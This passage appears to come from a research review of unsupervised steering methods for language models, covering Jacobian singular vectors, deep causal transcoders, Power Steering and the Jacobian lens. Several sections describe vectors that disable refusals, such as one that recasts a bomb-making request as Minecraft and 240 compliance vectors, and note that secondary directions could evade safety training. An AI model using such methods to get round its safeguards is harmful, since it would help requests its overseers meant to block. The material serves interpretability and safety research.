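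An out-of-date Jacobian can be good enough in practice. *FishBack* (2026) describes a steering method that moves an activation in 30 steps. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much computation as keeping the first one, and it was less accurate because each new estimate added more error than it removed. This shows that one Jacobian can be enough for a whole path in that setting. It doesn't show that the response along the path is linear, because the estimates were noisy and the method still updated a second matrix that depends on the output probabilities.

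### A transformer slice as a sum of gated pairs

In December 2024, Mack and Alex Turner proposed a model of the nonlinear response, called a deep causal transcoder (DCT). It approximates everything between the source and target layers with a network that has one hidden layer:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\; g(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\; u_\ell$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units links an input direction $v_\ell$ at the source layer to an output direction $u_\ell$ at the target layer. The function $g$ determines how the unit responds to a change along $v_\ell$, and $\alpha_\ell \ge 0$ sets its strength. The input directions serve as steering vectors, and *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) also uses them this way when it applies the method as a baseline.

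The hypothesis is that simple circuits control many high-level behaviours. For example, one layer might write along some direction when a request is harmful, and a later layer might read that direction and write along another that leads to refusal. If both layers lie between the source and target, the circuit adds one term of roughly this form to $\Delta$. Mack and Turner put whatever the sum doesn't capture in an error term, which they hope is small.

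One could fit such a network by trying random values of $\theta$ and recording the response. But a random vector in a large space is nearly perpendicular to every $v_\ell$, so it would hardly activate any unit. Mack and Turner instead match the derivatives of $\Delta$ at zero:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,\big\| R^k\, T^{(k)} - \hat T^{(k)} \big\|^2$$

Here $T^{(k)}$ contains all the $k$-th derivatives of the real response, and $\hat T^{(k)}$ contains those of the approximation. A larger $R$ gives more weight to higher-order derivatives, which matter more for longer pushes. $g$ determines which derivatives the approximation can match.

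| Version | $g(x)$ | What it fits | When it can recover the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x$ | First derivatives (the Jacobian) | The true directions are exactly perpendicular and their strengths differ |
| Quadratic | $x^2$ | Second derivatives | The true directions are not too closely aligned |
| Exponential | $e^x - 1$ | Derivatives of every order | No proof, but Mack and Turner think the quadratic condition may suffice |

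The recovery conditions assume that the error term is zero. The linear version reduces to the singular value decomposition above, so it can return at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. Many researchers think that models use far more features than that, in which case the features' directions could not all be exactly perpendicular.

### Why perpendicular directions are a problem

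Suppose the true input directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 60 degrees apart, have equal strength and write to perpendicular output directions. The Jacobian's top right singular vector is then halfway between them, 30 degrees from each. The second is perpendicular to the first and represents the contrast between the two features. Neither singular vector matches a true feature direction, and the Jacobian alone can't show this, because many different sets of directions give the same matrix.

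With the exponential response, the length of the push can separate the features:

| Length $R$ | Change from pushing along $v_1$ | Change from pushing halfway between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 17.6 |

At $R = 1$, a push along the mixture has a larger effect than a push along one feature, as the Jacobian predicts. At $R = 3$, the push along one feature has the larger effect, and the best direction lies within 3 degrees of a true feature direction. A nonlinear response can therefore reveal directions behind a closed gate and separate features that the Jacobian mixes together.

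The quadratic version relies on a similar fact about second derivatives, which form a three-dimensional grid of numbers instead of a matrix. Under suitable conditions, such a grid splits into component pairs in only one way. Finding the best split is computationally intractable in general, and in Mack and Turner's first attempts a standard method often converged to the same few uninteresting directions. A variant that makes the input directions perpendicular to each other at the start of each round worked better. Unlike the exponential version, the linear and quadratic versions do not determine the sign of each input direction.

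### Orthogonalised gradient iteration

For the exponential version, as long as the series of derivatives converges at length $R$, minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising

$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell \cdot \Delta(R v_\ell) \;-\; \frac12 \sum_{\ell,\,\ell'} \alpha_\ell \alpha_{\ell'}\,(u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell'})\left(e^{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'}} - 1\right)$$

The first sum rewards each input direction for moving the target layer along its partner. The second penalises pairs that duplicate one another. With a single pair, the best $u$ points along $\Delta(Rv)$, and the first term becomes proportional to the size of the change, $\|\Delta(Rv)\|$, so the method almost reduces to the original steering objective. One difference is that the transcoder averages the changes over tokens and prompts and then measures the size of the average, while the original search measures the size of each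 change and then combines the sizes.

Mack and Turner train the exponential version with a procedure they call orthogonalised gradient iteration:

1. Start with input directions from a cheap approximation to the Jacobian's singular vectors.
2. Replace the current input directions with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. This keeps them from all settling on the strongest feature.
3. Add each $R v_\ell$ at the source layer and record the change at the target layer. This change becomes the new $u_\ell$.
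4. Compute how $u_\ell \cdot \Delta(R v_\ell)$ would change with each entry of $v_\ell$, using the previous $u_\ell$. This gradient becomes the new $v_\ell$.
5. Scale all the new vectors to length one and return to step 2, usually about ten times in total.
6. Hold the directions fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the strengths $\alpha_\ell$.

The procedure leaves out the penalty for duplicates when it updates the directions, and relies on step 2 to keep them varied. Because step 4 replaces each input direction completely, the final directions don't have to be perpendicular. Making the output directions perpendicular as well gave less stable and less interesting results, possibly because many source directions write to fewer target directions.

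The algorithm can find directions that the derivation does not guarantee it will find. In the example with the gate, every derivative for $\theta_2$ at zero is zero, so matching derivatives would miss it, as the Jacobian does. But step 3 runs the real network at the full length $R$. With two input directions and $R = 2$, step 2 can turn the starting vectors into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the second opens the gate. In a large model, there is no guarantee that any of the vectors will open such a gate, because 512 directions cover only a fraction of a space with thousands of dimensions.

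Training all the vectors together makes the method much faster than the original search. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat has 4,096 entries per activation, so computing a full Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes through the slice. Ten rounds with 512 vectors take 5,120 passes. Mack and Turner report that for a model with 7 billion parameters and one prompt, the procedure finds 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor.

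### Choosing the length by calibration

If $R$ is too small, the Jacobian dominates the fit and the method can't separate features that aren't perpendicular. If it is too large, the fit depends mostly on high derivatives, which are probably noisy. Mack and Turner therefore look for the length at which the response stops being linear. They draw random unit vectors $w_j$, compare the real response with the linear prediction,

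$$E(R) = \sum_j \big\| \Delta(R w_j) - R\,J w_j \big\|^2$$

and increase $R$ until $E(R)$ reaches a fixed value, $\lambda = 0.5$.

If the test vectors in the gate example were the two axes, the linear prediction would be exact along $\theta_1$ and have an error of $16(R-1)^2$ along $\theta_2$. This error reaches 0.5 at $R \approx 1.18$, just above the length at which the search switches to $\theta_2$. But in a real model, a random vector usually doesn't open a particular gate, so the procedure measures where the network as a whole becomes nonlinear. It then suits a particular feature only if most important features have gates that open at similar lengths.

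With a distance of ten layers, $\lambda = 0.5$ worked on several models, including one twice as deep as the 7-billion-parameter model. But a length that suits training the vectors isn't always right for steering with them. On a modified version of Mistral-7B, the calibrated length of 0.21 was too small to have any meaningful effect in steering, and Mack and Turner used four times that length.

### The ranking of the four versions

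Mack and Turner compared the versions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, with layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target. Each version supplied 512 directions and used the same calibration. They scored each version by how well its best vector generalised in weakening refusals. The exponential version scored highest, followed by the quadratic version, a "projected" linear version and the full Jacobian. Varying the number of training prompts from 2 to 16 made little difference.

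The projected linear version compresses the change at the target layer to 32 numbers, each a random weighted sum of the layer's entries. It then takes the right singular vectors of the Jacobian of those 32 numbers. This requires far fewer backward passes but yields at most 32 meaningful directions.

The ranking fits the argument for nonlinear methods, but the sizes of the gaps fit it less well. The first three versions scored similarly and the full Jacobian scored far lower, so the largest gap is between two linear methods. Mack and Turner take this gap as evidence that strictly perpendicular directions are harmful. That can't be the whole explanation, because the projected version's right singular vectors are also perpendicular to one another. But they are random mixtures of the full Jacobian's singular vectors, and a mixture might suit a behaviour that is spread over several of them.

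Mack and Turner recommend trying the projected linear version first when looking for a single prominent behaviour. They prefer the exponential version for listing as many behaviours as possible, and their impression is that the projected version misses many interesting vectors. They did not measure this, although finding behaviours that nobody has named is the main reason to search this way.

### Power Steering

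Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), make the case for the linear approach. Their method, Power Steering, finds the top right singular vectors without computing the whole Jacobian. It starts from a random vector and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{J^\top J v}{\|J^\top J v\|}$$

Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along $v_i$ by $s_i^2$ before rescaling. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2 and the starting vector has equal components along both directions, the first component is about 58 times as large as the second after five rounds. Automatic differentiation can compute $Jv$ and $J^\top(Jv)$ without storing the matrix. To find several vectors, the method updates a block of them together, makes them perpendicular to each other after each round, and finally rotates them to separate the singular vectors. The process requires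 about 15 forward passes per layer pair.

*Power Steering*, a post from March 2026, reports that the method took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors to find the top 12 vectors for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B, using one prompt. The target layer mattered less than one might expect. With layer 14 as the source, the top vectors for target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

A vector's singular value did not reliably predict whether it was useful. Sometimes a lower-ranked vector changed the output probabilities most, and sometimes a large change in probabilities affected only the formatting. Beyond about the fifth vector, the singular values were nearly equal, so the individual vectors are poorly determined because any rotation among them fits almost as well. Some useful vectors still came from this part of the list. Adding vectors of a fixed length produced incoherent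 text at early layers and had little effect at late ones, because the typical size of a block's output varies about fiftyfold across the model. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream fixed both problems.

The post also repeats Mack's arithmetic experiment on a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The prompt again encouraged the model to answer without showing its working. Across 378 layer pairs, the best vector raised accuracy on similar prompts from 6% to 90%. The post tested two of the vectors on further problems:

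| Task | Vector from layers 7 and 25 | Vector from layers 9 and 18 | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same format as the training prompt | 80.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Sums with two-digit numbers | 71.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Three variables instead of two | 85.0% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Several operations in a row | 83.8% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Word problems, easy | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Word problems, hard | 68.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

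So a linear method can find step-by-step reasoning, which had been the clearest success of the nonlinear search. Accuracy was higher than in Mack's experiment, but that doesn't show that the linear method is better at this, because the model was different and the best vector came from a much larger pool. Steering also didn't add any ability to calculate. The unsteered model got 97.5% of direct multiplications right, so its low scores in the first four rows probably reflect the format of the questions. Steering made the model do worse on hard word problems, possibly because the post kept a vector length tuned for the other format.

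### Comparison with labelled steering

Ayyub and Strand compared three methods on Qwen3-14B: Power Steering, Mack's 2024 search and a difference of means computed from labelled examples. They used seven sets of questions that Anthropic wrote to test AI systems for risky tendencies. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers at the first token, and they had a second language model judge the steered model's text.

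Ayyub and Strand report that both unsupervised methods steered more strongly than the labelled method and produced vectors that transferred better between question sets. Power Steering came close to Mack's search on the first-token measure, but Mack's search did modestly better on written text.

This differs from the usual result that labels help, and an earlier version of the comparison suggests a partial explanation. In the March post, each unsupervised method produced 12 vectors, and the author picked one by looking at the answers on the evaluation questions. The labelled method produced only one vector, so it did not benefit from this selection. The selection also relied on labels, because the author had to know which answer showed the behaviour.

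The labelled vector had one clear advantage in the post, which was that the model still chose one of the two answers at every strength. With the unsupervised vectors, unclear answers became much more common at high strengths. Every method also failed to produce the intended answer on many questions, so a vector can shift the model towards the intended answer on average and still fail on a large share of individual questions.

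### Averaging Jacobians over prompts

A Jacobian from one prompt may describe what that prompt makes the model do rather than how the model generally responds. One remedy is to average over many prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which averages the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last layer over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Combining this average with the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation along that direction tends to make the model produce the token, now or later in the text. The method needs no labelled pairs, and each direction is named by its token, but it covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

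Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what averaging selects. Let $\bar J$ be the averaged Jacobian. For any unit vector $v$,

$$\|\bar J v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the response, $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent its direction is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both consistencies range from 0 to 1. Suppose a push along A moves the target by +3 on one prompt and by −3 on another, while a push along B moves it by +1 on both. The Jacobian of either prompt ranks A first. In the average, A's effects cancel and B comes first.

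The singular vectors of a Jacobian averaged over prompts can differ greatly from those of any single prompt's Jacobian. Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of average and individual Jacobians differ markedly in four open models. They also prove that a direction selected using the averaged Jacobian may account for almost none or almost all of the variation in activations. The averaged Jacobian and PCA can therefore identify completely different directions as important.

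Averaging over prompts can also reveal a gated direction. In the earlier example, suppose the gate is already open on a quarter of the prompts. The derivative for $\theta_2$ is 4 on those and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1, compared with 0.5 for $\theta_1$. Still, averaging isn't always worth the extra computation. In the March post's tests on Qwen3-14B, vectors from the combined Jacobians of 32 prompts did about as well as vectors from one prompt.

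How the change is measured also matters. *an exploration of the j lens* steers Gemma-4-31B with singular vectors of an averaged Jacobian. It first measured a change by its length at the final layer. By that measure, a few directions seemed to account for nearly all the influence, but steering along them did very little. The measure ignored Gemma's last normalisation step, which shrinks some directions about 30 times more than others. The results became easier to interpret with a measure based on the words the model was likely to use. One end of the strongest direction at layer 30 produced businesslike text, and the other produced personal, rather old-fashioned British narration. Mack's objective also measures raw length at the target layer, so it could have the same problem, and following the nonlinear response would not fix it.

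### Sensitive directions can be unreliable

A direction that strongly affects later layers on one prompt may have a different effect on another. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied this with the second derivatives of a loss that is low when a steered model starts its answer with a chosen word. They call a direction sharp when these derivatives are large along it, which means that a small change to the steering vector can have a large effect. The main part of the matrix of second derivatives has the form $J^\top H J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the word scores and $H$ depends on the output probabilities. Sharp directions are therefore related to the right singular vectors of $J$, although $H$ gives little weight to directions that would change the probabilities only after a larger steering change.

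Azizi and colleagues took labelled steering vectors and kept only the part along the 15 sharpest directions. Steering with this part moved the model the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Removing it from the original vectors reduced their squared length by only 1–5% in most cases, and improved the steered text in all 25 settings tested.

Azizi and colleagues attribute the reversals to a Jacobian that varies erratically between inputs. This explanation fits the reversal rates near 50% better than the highest ones. On refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was in the wrong direction on every input at all three layers, so the opposite vector might have steered the model as intended. The labelled vectors had the wrong sign in most layers on three of the four tasks, which may account for some of the reversals. The experiment is still a good reason to test a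 sensitive direction on many inputs, and with both signs, before naming it. The mapping in the March post used only one sign of each singular vector, so it may have missed some behaviours.

### How both results could hold

Power Steering's success seems hard to reconcile with the full Jacobian's poor score in Mack and Turner's test, especially since the March post found that top singular vectors from several layers weakened refusals. A difference in how the two calculations treat tokens could explain much of this. Mack and Turner average the change over tokens before taking derivatives, so responses that point in opposite directions at different tokens cancel, like those of A in the example above. The code in the March post keeps each token's response separate, as the original search does.

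The linear method also had more chances to find a vector that worked in the March post, which searched many pairs of layers and adjusted the length to the layer. Mack and Turner used one pair and one calibrated length. The March post's test on Qwen3-14B did use a single pair, but it compared Power Steering with Mack's 2024 search, not with an exponential transcoder. The tests also used different models, and Mack and Turner note that their method's results depend on the model.

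The task matters because a linear approximation works best near a boundary. If the prompt in the gated example already put $\theta_2$ at 1.1, its derivative would be 4, and the Jacobian would rank it first. Ayyub and Strand find that steering is easiest on prompts with "decision forks", where the model could plausibly go either way. A multiple-choice question is such a prompt. On open-ended stories and code, the post mostly found changes in style and format. However, one low-ranked vector sometimes made Qwen3-8B refuse a harmless role-play request, so the Jacobian isn't limited to behaviours the model is already close to showing.

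The choice of measure could explain the remaining gap between Power Steering and Mack's search. The first-token score measures an immediate effect, which a derivative should predict fairly well. In longer text, each steered token becomes part of the input for the next, so the effects of small differences between vectors can accumulate.

The linear approximation seems good enough for prominent behaviours on prompts like these, and it takes little compute, which is a strong reason to try it first. There is much less evidence that it is enough for behaviours that are far from being triggered, where the gate example suggests that a nonlinear search should have its greatest advantage. Neither study compared exponential transcoders with Power Steering. A fair test would use the same layers, lengths and number of vectors for both methods, choose among the vectors on separate prompts, and count the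 distinct behaviours each method finds.

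## What a found direction means and whether it belongs to the model

A vector that makes a model talk about a video game may switch on a feature the model has for that game. Or it may push the activations into a state that no text would produce, which the later layers happen to turn into talk of the game. The vector is evidence of how the model works only in the first case. Otherwise it shows only what someone can make the model do. Fluent and consistent answers are compatible with both explanations, so knowing what a vector does doesn't establish whether the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it.

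### From a striking answer to a name

Mack's main examples come from the search on Qwen-14B-Chat that used a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions. One of the 32 vectors led the model to set its answer in the video game Minecraft, and another led it to set its answer in the tabletop game Dungeons and Dragons. Mack tested whether these themes carried over to other prompts by reusing the vectors on unrelated questions that a player and a non-player would understand differently.

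| Question | No steering | "Minecraft" vector | "Dungeons and Dragons" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I tame a wolf? | Approach slowly and build trust | Put out a bowl of raw fish | – |
| How can I mine for diamonds? | Describes industrial machinery | Dig deep with a pickaxe | Make a check against your Mining skill |
| Is there a diamond in the box? | Has no information | Explains where the game hides diamonds | Yes, worth 10 gold pieces |
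| How can I become invisible? | Not possible | – | Use a spell or potion |

With the Minecraft vector applied, every answer was about the game, including one on taming a cat. So the vector changes which context the model assumes, even for questions unrelated to bombs.

But the steered model also got facts about the game wrong. It gave raw fish as a way to tame wolves, which doesn't work in Minecraft, and its answer about cats included cooking salmon to obtain raw fish. The unsteered model gave correct information when Mack asked about taming a wolf in Minecraft. Mack concludes that the vector activates a Minecraft context that generalises, but disrupts some of the model's knowledge. If the vector had only the effect of the word "Minecraft", the steered model should have given the same facts as the unsteered model gives when that word is in the prompt, so at least part of the vector's effect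 must be different.

The names are also provisional. When asked about invisibility, the model with the Dungeons and Dragons vector also listed methods from Pathfinder, Shadowrun and Cyberpunk, so "tabletop role-playing" would be a better name. One of the two vectors that weakened refusals seemed at first to make the model answer seriously, but longer conversations showed that it was treating the requests as part of a story unless Mack reminded it that they weren't. With the other vector, the model tended to treat them as a simulation.

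Mack and Turner later found a vector that made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model recast requests in terms of music theory. A "bomb" became a powerful chord, and identity theft became borrowing a melody. Mack's impression is that larger models are better at justifying why they are talking about the steered topic. If so, coherent answers are weaker evidence in larger models, because a capable model can give a sensible answer even when the steering is crude.

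### Subtracting and removing the direction

Subtracting a vector tests whether its direction works as an axis with opposite behaviours at the two ends. When Mack subtracted each of the two vectors that weakened refusals, the model began to refuse harmless requests. With the first vector, it called those requests dangerous. The second had a weaker effect. The model still explained how to bake a pie, and when it did refuse, it said it didn't know how. Only the first vector looks like an axis of harmfulness, and this difference between the two was hard to see when Mack added them.

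An opposite effect is less informative than it seems when the vector is short. For a push of length $R$ along $v$, the change at the target layer is approximately

$$\Delta(\pm Rv) \approx \pm R\,a + R^2\, b$$

where $a$ comes from the first derivatives and $b$ from the second. When $R$ is small, the first term dominates, so reversing the vector reverses the change whatever the direction means. When $R$ is large, the second term may dominate, and both signs then change the activation in the same way. Subtraction can also do nothing at all. If the direction opens a gate that is normally shut, the opposite push leaves it shut, although the model may well use the direction.

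Labelled directions can have lopsided effects too. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, steered Qwen3-32B along a direction that separates its usual assistant character from other roles. When prompted to play a harmful character, the unsteered model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests across nine languages. A push of 0.75 towards the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, while a push of 0.5 the other way raised it only to 57.7%. Per unit of steering, the drop was nearly three times as large as the rise.

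Removing a direction tests whether the model depends on it. For a unit vector $u$, removal replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

which has no component along $u$. If the unsteered model then stops showing a behaviour, it was probably relying on $u$. With a transcoder, one can remove either an input direction or the output direction paired with it.

One reader pointed out in the online discussion of Mack's work that removing a direction can also create unnatural states. Suppose the model uses direction $b$ but never the perpendicular direction $d$, and an activation is $2b$. Removing the direction $(b-d)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves $b + d$, which contains equal amounts of the used and unused directions.

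### Reading a direction as words

The Jacobian lens, introduced above, can suggest a meaning for a direction without generating any text. To read an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* takes the averaged Jacobian $J_\ell$ and computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation step, and the matrix $W_U$ turns the result into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens form a word list for the activation. One can also approximate a steering vector as a sum of typically no more than 25 word directions, each with a positive weight.

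Yoo and colleagues applied the lens to their assistant direction, computed separately in 31 languages. In 26 of the languages, the first word direction in the approximation was "recommendations" or "policies". When they instead ranked all tokens by how well they matched the direction, nouns related to assistance ranked highest and most of the lowest-ranked tokens were Chinese literary terms. The literary terms make sense if the opposite of the assistant is a character in a story, but a person has to supply that interpretation.

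The readable part of a direction can be small and still strongly affect the model's answers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens paper split vectors for various concepts into a readable part, which was a sum of 16 word directions, and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a vector's variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item from a category and swapped that item's vector for another's, with all changes scaled to the same size. Swapping the readable parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%. A word list can therefore capture what a vector makes the model say while leaving out most of the vector, and the omitted part may have other effects.

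A readout shows a concept such as "prompt injection" only as two separate words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and some readouts make no sense to people. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, which is a problem for Mack's vectors because their source layer is usually in or near that part of the model. One could instead read the change that the vector causes at a later layer.

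Ostrow and colleagues show how the word directions relate to the singular vectors discussed above. If $J_\ell$ has singular values $s_i$ with right and left singular vectors $v_i$ and $u_i$, and $w_q$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $q$, then that token's direction is

$$j_q = \sum_i s_i\,(u_i \cdot w_q)\, v_i$$

Each word direction is a mixture of the right singular vectors, weighted towards those with large and consistent effects across contexts. A direction that matters only when a rare trigger is present would contribute little to the average, so the lens may represent it poorly.

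Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review the method. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda judges the lens useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and he expects misses and false positives. He and two students reproduced the paper's multilingual results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but not its results on poetry or arithmetic.

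They also noticed that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences. Steering against those tokens' directions made the model miss more puns and rhymes, but removing the directions had little effect. Negative steering can push the activation's component along a direction well past zero, to values it may never take on ordinary text, whereas removal only sets that component to zero. Nanda therefore warns that it is hard to rule out that the steering simply breaks the model.

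### Hundreds of vectors for one behaviour

If each concept had exactly one direction, perpendicular vectors should do different things. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* started with a vector from Mack's search that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. The author then trained new vectors at layer 8, one at a time, to reproduce the average activation that the original produced at layer 16. Each new vector had to be perpendicular to the original and to all the vectors trained before it.

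This model's activations have 2,048 entries, so no more than 2,048 such vectors can exist. The procedure produced 1,558 before the rest shrank towards zero. Most of the vectors up to the high 800s made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in another language such as JavaScript. For about the first 700, the next-token probabilities on the test prompt stayed very close to those under the original vector. After about the 1,030th, the model mostly wrote no code and either refused the request in the test prompt or complied with it.

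One of the post's two possible explanations is redundancy. The model may store common concepts in many directions so that it can use whichever interferes least with everything else it is representing. One pattern supports this: vectors for code and for complying with harmful requests had many working substitutes, while vectors that made the model speak as an alien species or write a science problem had few. But the author noticed this pattern only afterwards, and doubts that a model would need 800 directions for code.

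The other explanation is that the new vectors are adversarial, meaning they exploit responses that ordinary text never triggers. The original vector had a length of 7, and the new ones were much longer. When the author shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual. However, the training did not penalise length, so shorter substitutes might exist. The new vectors worked on other prompts too, which the author counts against the adversarial explanation.

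The vectors might also be noisy copies of a single direction $g$, with only their component along $g$ having an effect. If 800 perpendicular vectors of length $L$ share $g$ equally, each has a component of at most $L/\sqrt{800}$, or about $L/28$, along it, so the vectors would have to be long, as they were. But if every vector has the same component along $g$, so does their average, which should still make the model write code. The average of the first two vectors did so only sometimes, the average of three made the model comply without code, and the average of 20 produced the usual refusal. These results fit better with separate directions that each work only above a minimum length, since averaging 20 perpendicular vectors leaves only a twentieth of each. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a few averages on one prompt.

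Mack and Turner similarly found many vectors that seemed to stop Qwen1.5-7B-Chat from refusing harmful requests. They scored each vector by how much more likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" than with "Sorry". Of 512 vectors from a transcoder, 240 scored above 5, and all of these seemed to make the model comply. The 240 vectors are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others, but this is a much weaker condition than being perpendicular. The absolute cosine similarity between two of them averaged 0.36. If nearly all those similarities are positive, the vectors have a good deal in common, since a typical one has a similarity of about 0.6 with the average of the whole set.

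Mack and Turner then compared adding directions with removing them:

| Change to the model | Individual directions, mean score | Best individual direction | Average direction | Top singular vector of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add input direction | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 | 10.31 |
| Remove input direction | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 | 6.78 |
| Remove output direction | −3.91 | 1.73 | 2.55 | 2.90 |

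Adding the average direction worked better than adding a typical vector but worse than adding the best one. If each vector were the same true direction plus random noise, the average should have beaten them all. Removing the average, however, worked better than removing any individual direction. Mack and Turner suggest that the model normally uses one primary direction to process harmful requests, while many secondary directions can also produce compliance when added. This would fit a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, who stopped a model from refusing by removing one direction found with labels.

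On this account, most of the 240 vectors show ways to manipulate the model, not how it ordinarily recognises harm. They would still matter for safety, because training that protects only against the primary direction could leave the model open to manipulation through the others. The output directions score lower, and Mack and Turner think they may capture a side effect of the decision to refuse rather than the decision itself.

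### The off-distribution objection

The doubt about secondary directions applies to unsupervised steering vectors in general. Shortly after Mack published the method, a reader objected that the vectors can push activations outside the range that real text produces. The vectors would then show how a network can be made to work, which may differ from how it normally works. The reader had considered allowing only pushes along directions in which the activations for a given prompt vary, but did not think this would be enough, because a familiar direction can still be unnaturally strong or appear at the wrong token.

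Another reader replied that nobody knows exactly where the range of natural activations ends. A modest sample of text would underestimate it, and people do write strange prompts, including attacks on the model. The reader proposed searching for a text that has the same effect as the vector. If no prompt that is even close to readable has that effect, the vector probably produces activations that text can't.

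Defenders of the method also point out that the search doesn't aim at a particular behaviour. An optimiser that can freely adjust a model's input can make even a network with random weights output a chosen fact, so success at a chosen target is weak evidence of what the network has learned. Mack's optimiser only makes later activations change, and Mack did not choose Minecraft as a target. This is a good answer to the worry that the optimiser wrote the behaviour into the vector, but the later layers could still be turning an unfamiliar input into some familiar kind of text. The test by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim is more relevant to that possibility, but it found at most slight special treatment of Mack's directions.

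How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. It matters for studying how a model answers ordinary questions, but it matters little for studying what an attacker with access to the weights could do, because such an attacker can add any vector. An auditor looking for a backdoor is in between, because restricting the search to familiar activations could exclude the backdoor's direction.

### A guarantee that depends on sparse causes

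Unsupervised searches usually have no proof that they find the factors a model actually uses. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues gave such a proof under two assumptions in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (2025). They sort a model's responses into behaviour classes, for example by how likely it is to refuse, and assume that a few hidden concepts determine the class. The first assumption is that each class's log-probability is a linear function of the concepts, up to a shared constant. The second is that for every concept, some pair of classes differs only in that concept, so changing it is necessary, and sometimes sufficient, to move an example from one class to the other.

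Their running example is a model that predicts from a short biography whether someone has a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its prediction depends only on gender, so male and female accountants fall into different classes.

Under the first assumption alone, a network trained to predict the classes recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture and a shift. Suppose a change in gender should be (1, 0) and a change in occupation (0, 1), but the network represents them as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each then changes both coordinates. Goyal and colleagues add a loss that compares examples from two classes $k$ and $l$:

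$$\min_{i,j}\,\big\|\hat z_{l,j} - \hat z_{k,i} - \hat\delta_{kl}\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat z$ is the learned representation of an example, and $\hat\delta_{kl}$ is a learned shift with a single nonzero entry. The loss is low if some pair of examples from the two classes differs in only one coordinate. This rules out the mixture and leaves only the order and scale of the coordinates undetermined.

On artificial data, the recovered coordinates had average correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true concepts, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for versions without the sparsity loss. The researchers also tested the method on real biographies with simulated salary judgements, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for prediction without the sparsity loss and 0.51 for the two most predictive features of a sparse autoencoder. However, the researchers designed the simulated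 judgements to satisfy their assumption, and the autoencoder had not been trained to predict the judgements.

Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to real refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts by the model's probability of refusing, without using the prompts' own labels. The method returned two coordinates, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic. There are no known correct coordinates to check these against, and they acknowledge that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify in real models. The method avoids the off-distribution objection because it learns from activations that real prompts produce. But someone must first choose the behaviour to study, and the researchers leave steering to future work.

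### Choosing a few vectors out of many

Mack singled out four of the 32 vectors in the refusal experiment. If a meaningless vector had a 5% chance of producing a striking answer to the prompt, a search that returned 32 of them would produce at least one striking answer 81% of the time. The answer that drew attention to a vector is therefore weak evidence of what the vector means.

Testing a vector on new prompts helps a great deal in judging what it means. If each new question had an independent 5% chance of a Minecraft answer, the chance of four in a row would be 1 in 160,000. The real odds are less extreme, because a vector's effects on similar questions aren't independent and because questions about taming animals and mining diamonds already suit the game. Asking the same questions under the other vectors would show how often these questions lead to Minecraft answers anyway. Questions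 with no link to games, such as one about tax, would show how far the theme spreads.

A stricter control would mix the found vectors with random ones long enough to alter the text about as much. A reader who doesn't know which vectors are random would name each one from its answers to one set of prompts. A second reader would then use the names to match the vectors to their answers on a new set. With 32 vectors, guessing would get about 3% of the matches right. The found vectors should do clearly better than both guessing and the random vectors, and the results should include the names that failed. Word lists from the Jacobian lens need the same control, since every vector, even a random one, has some highest-scoring tokens.

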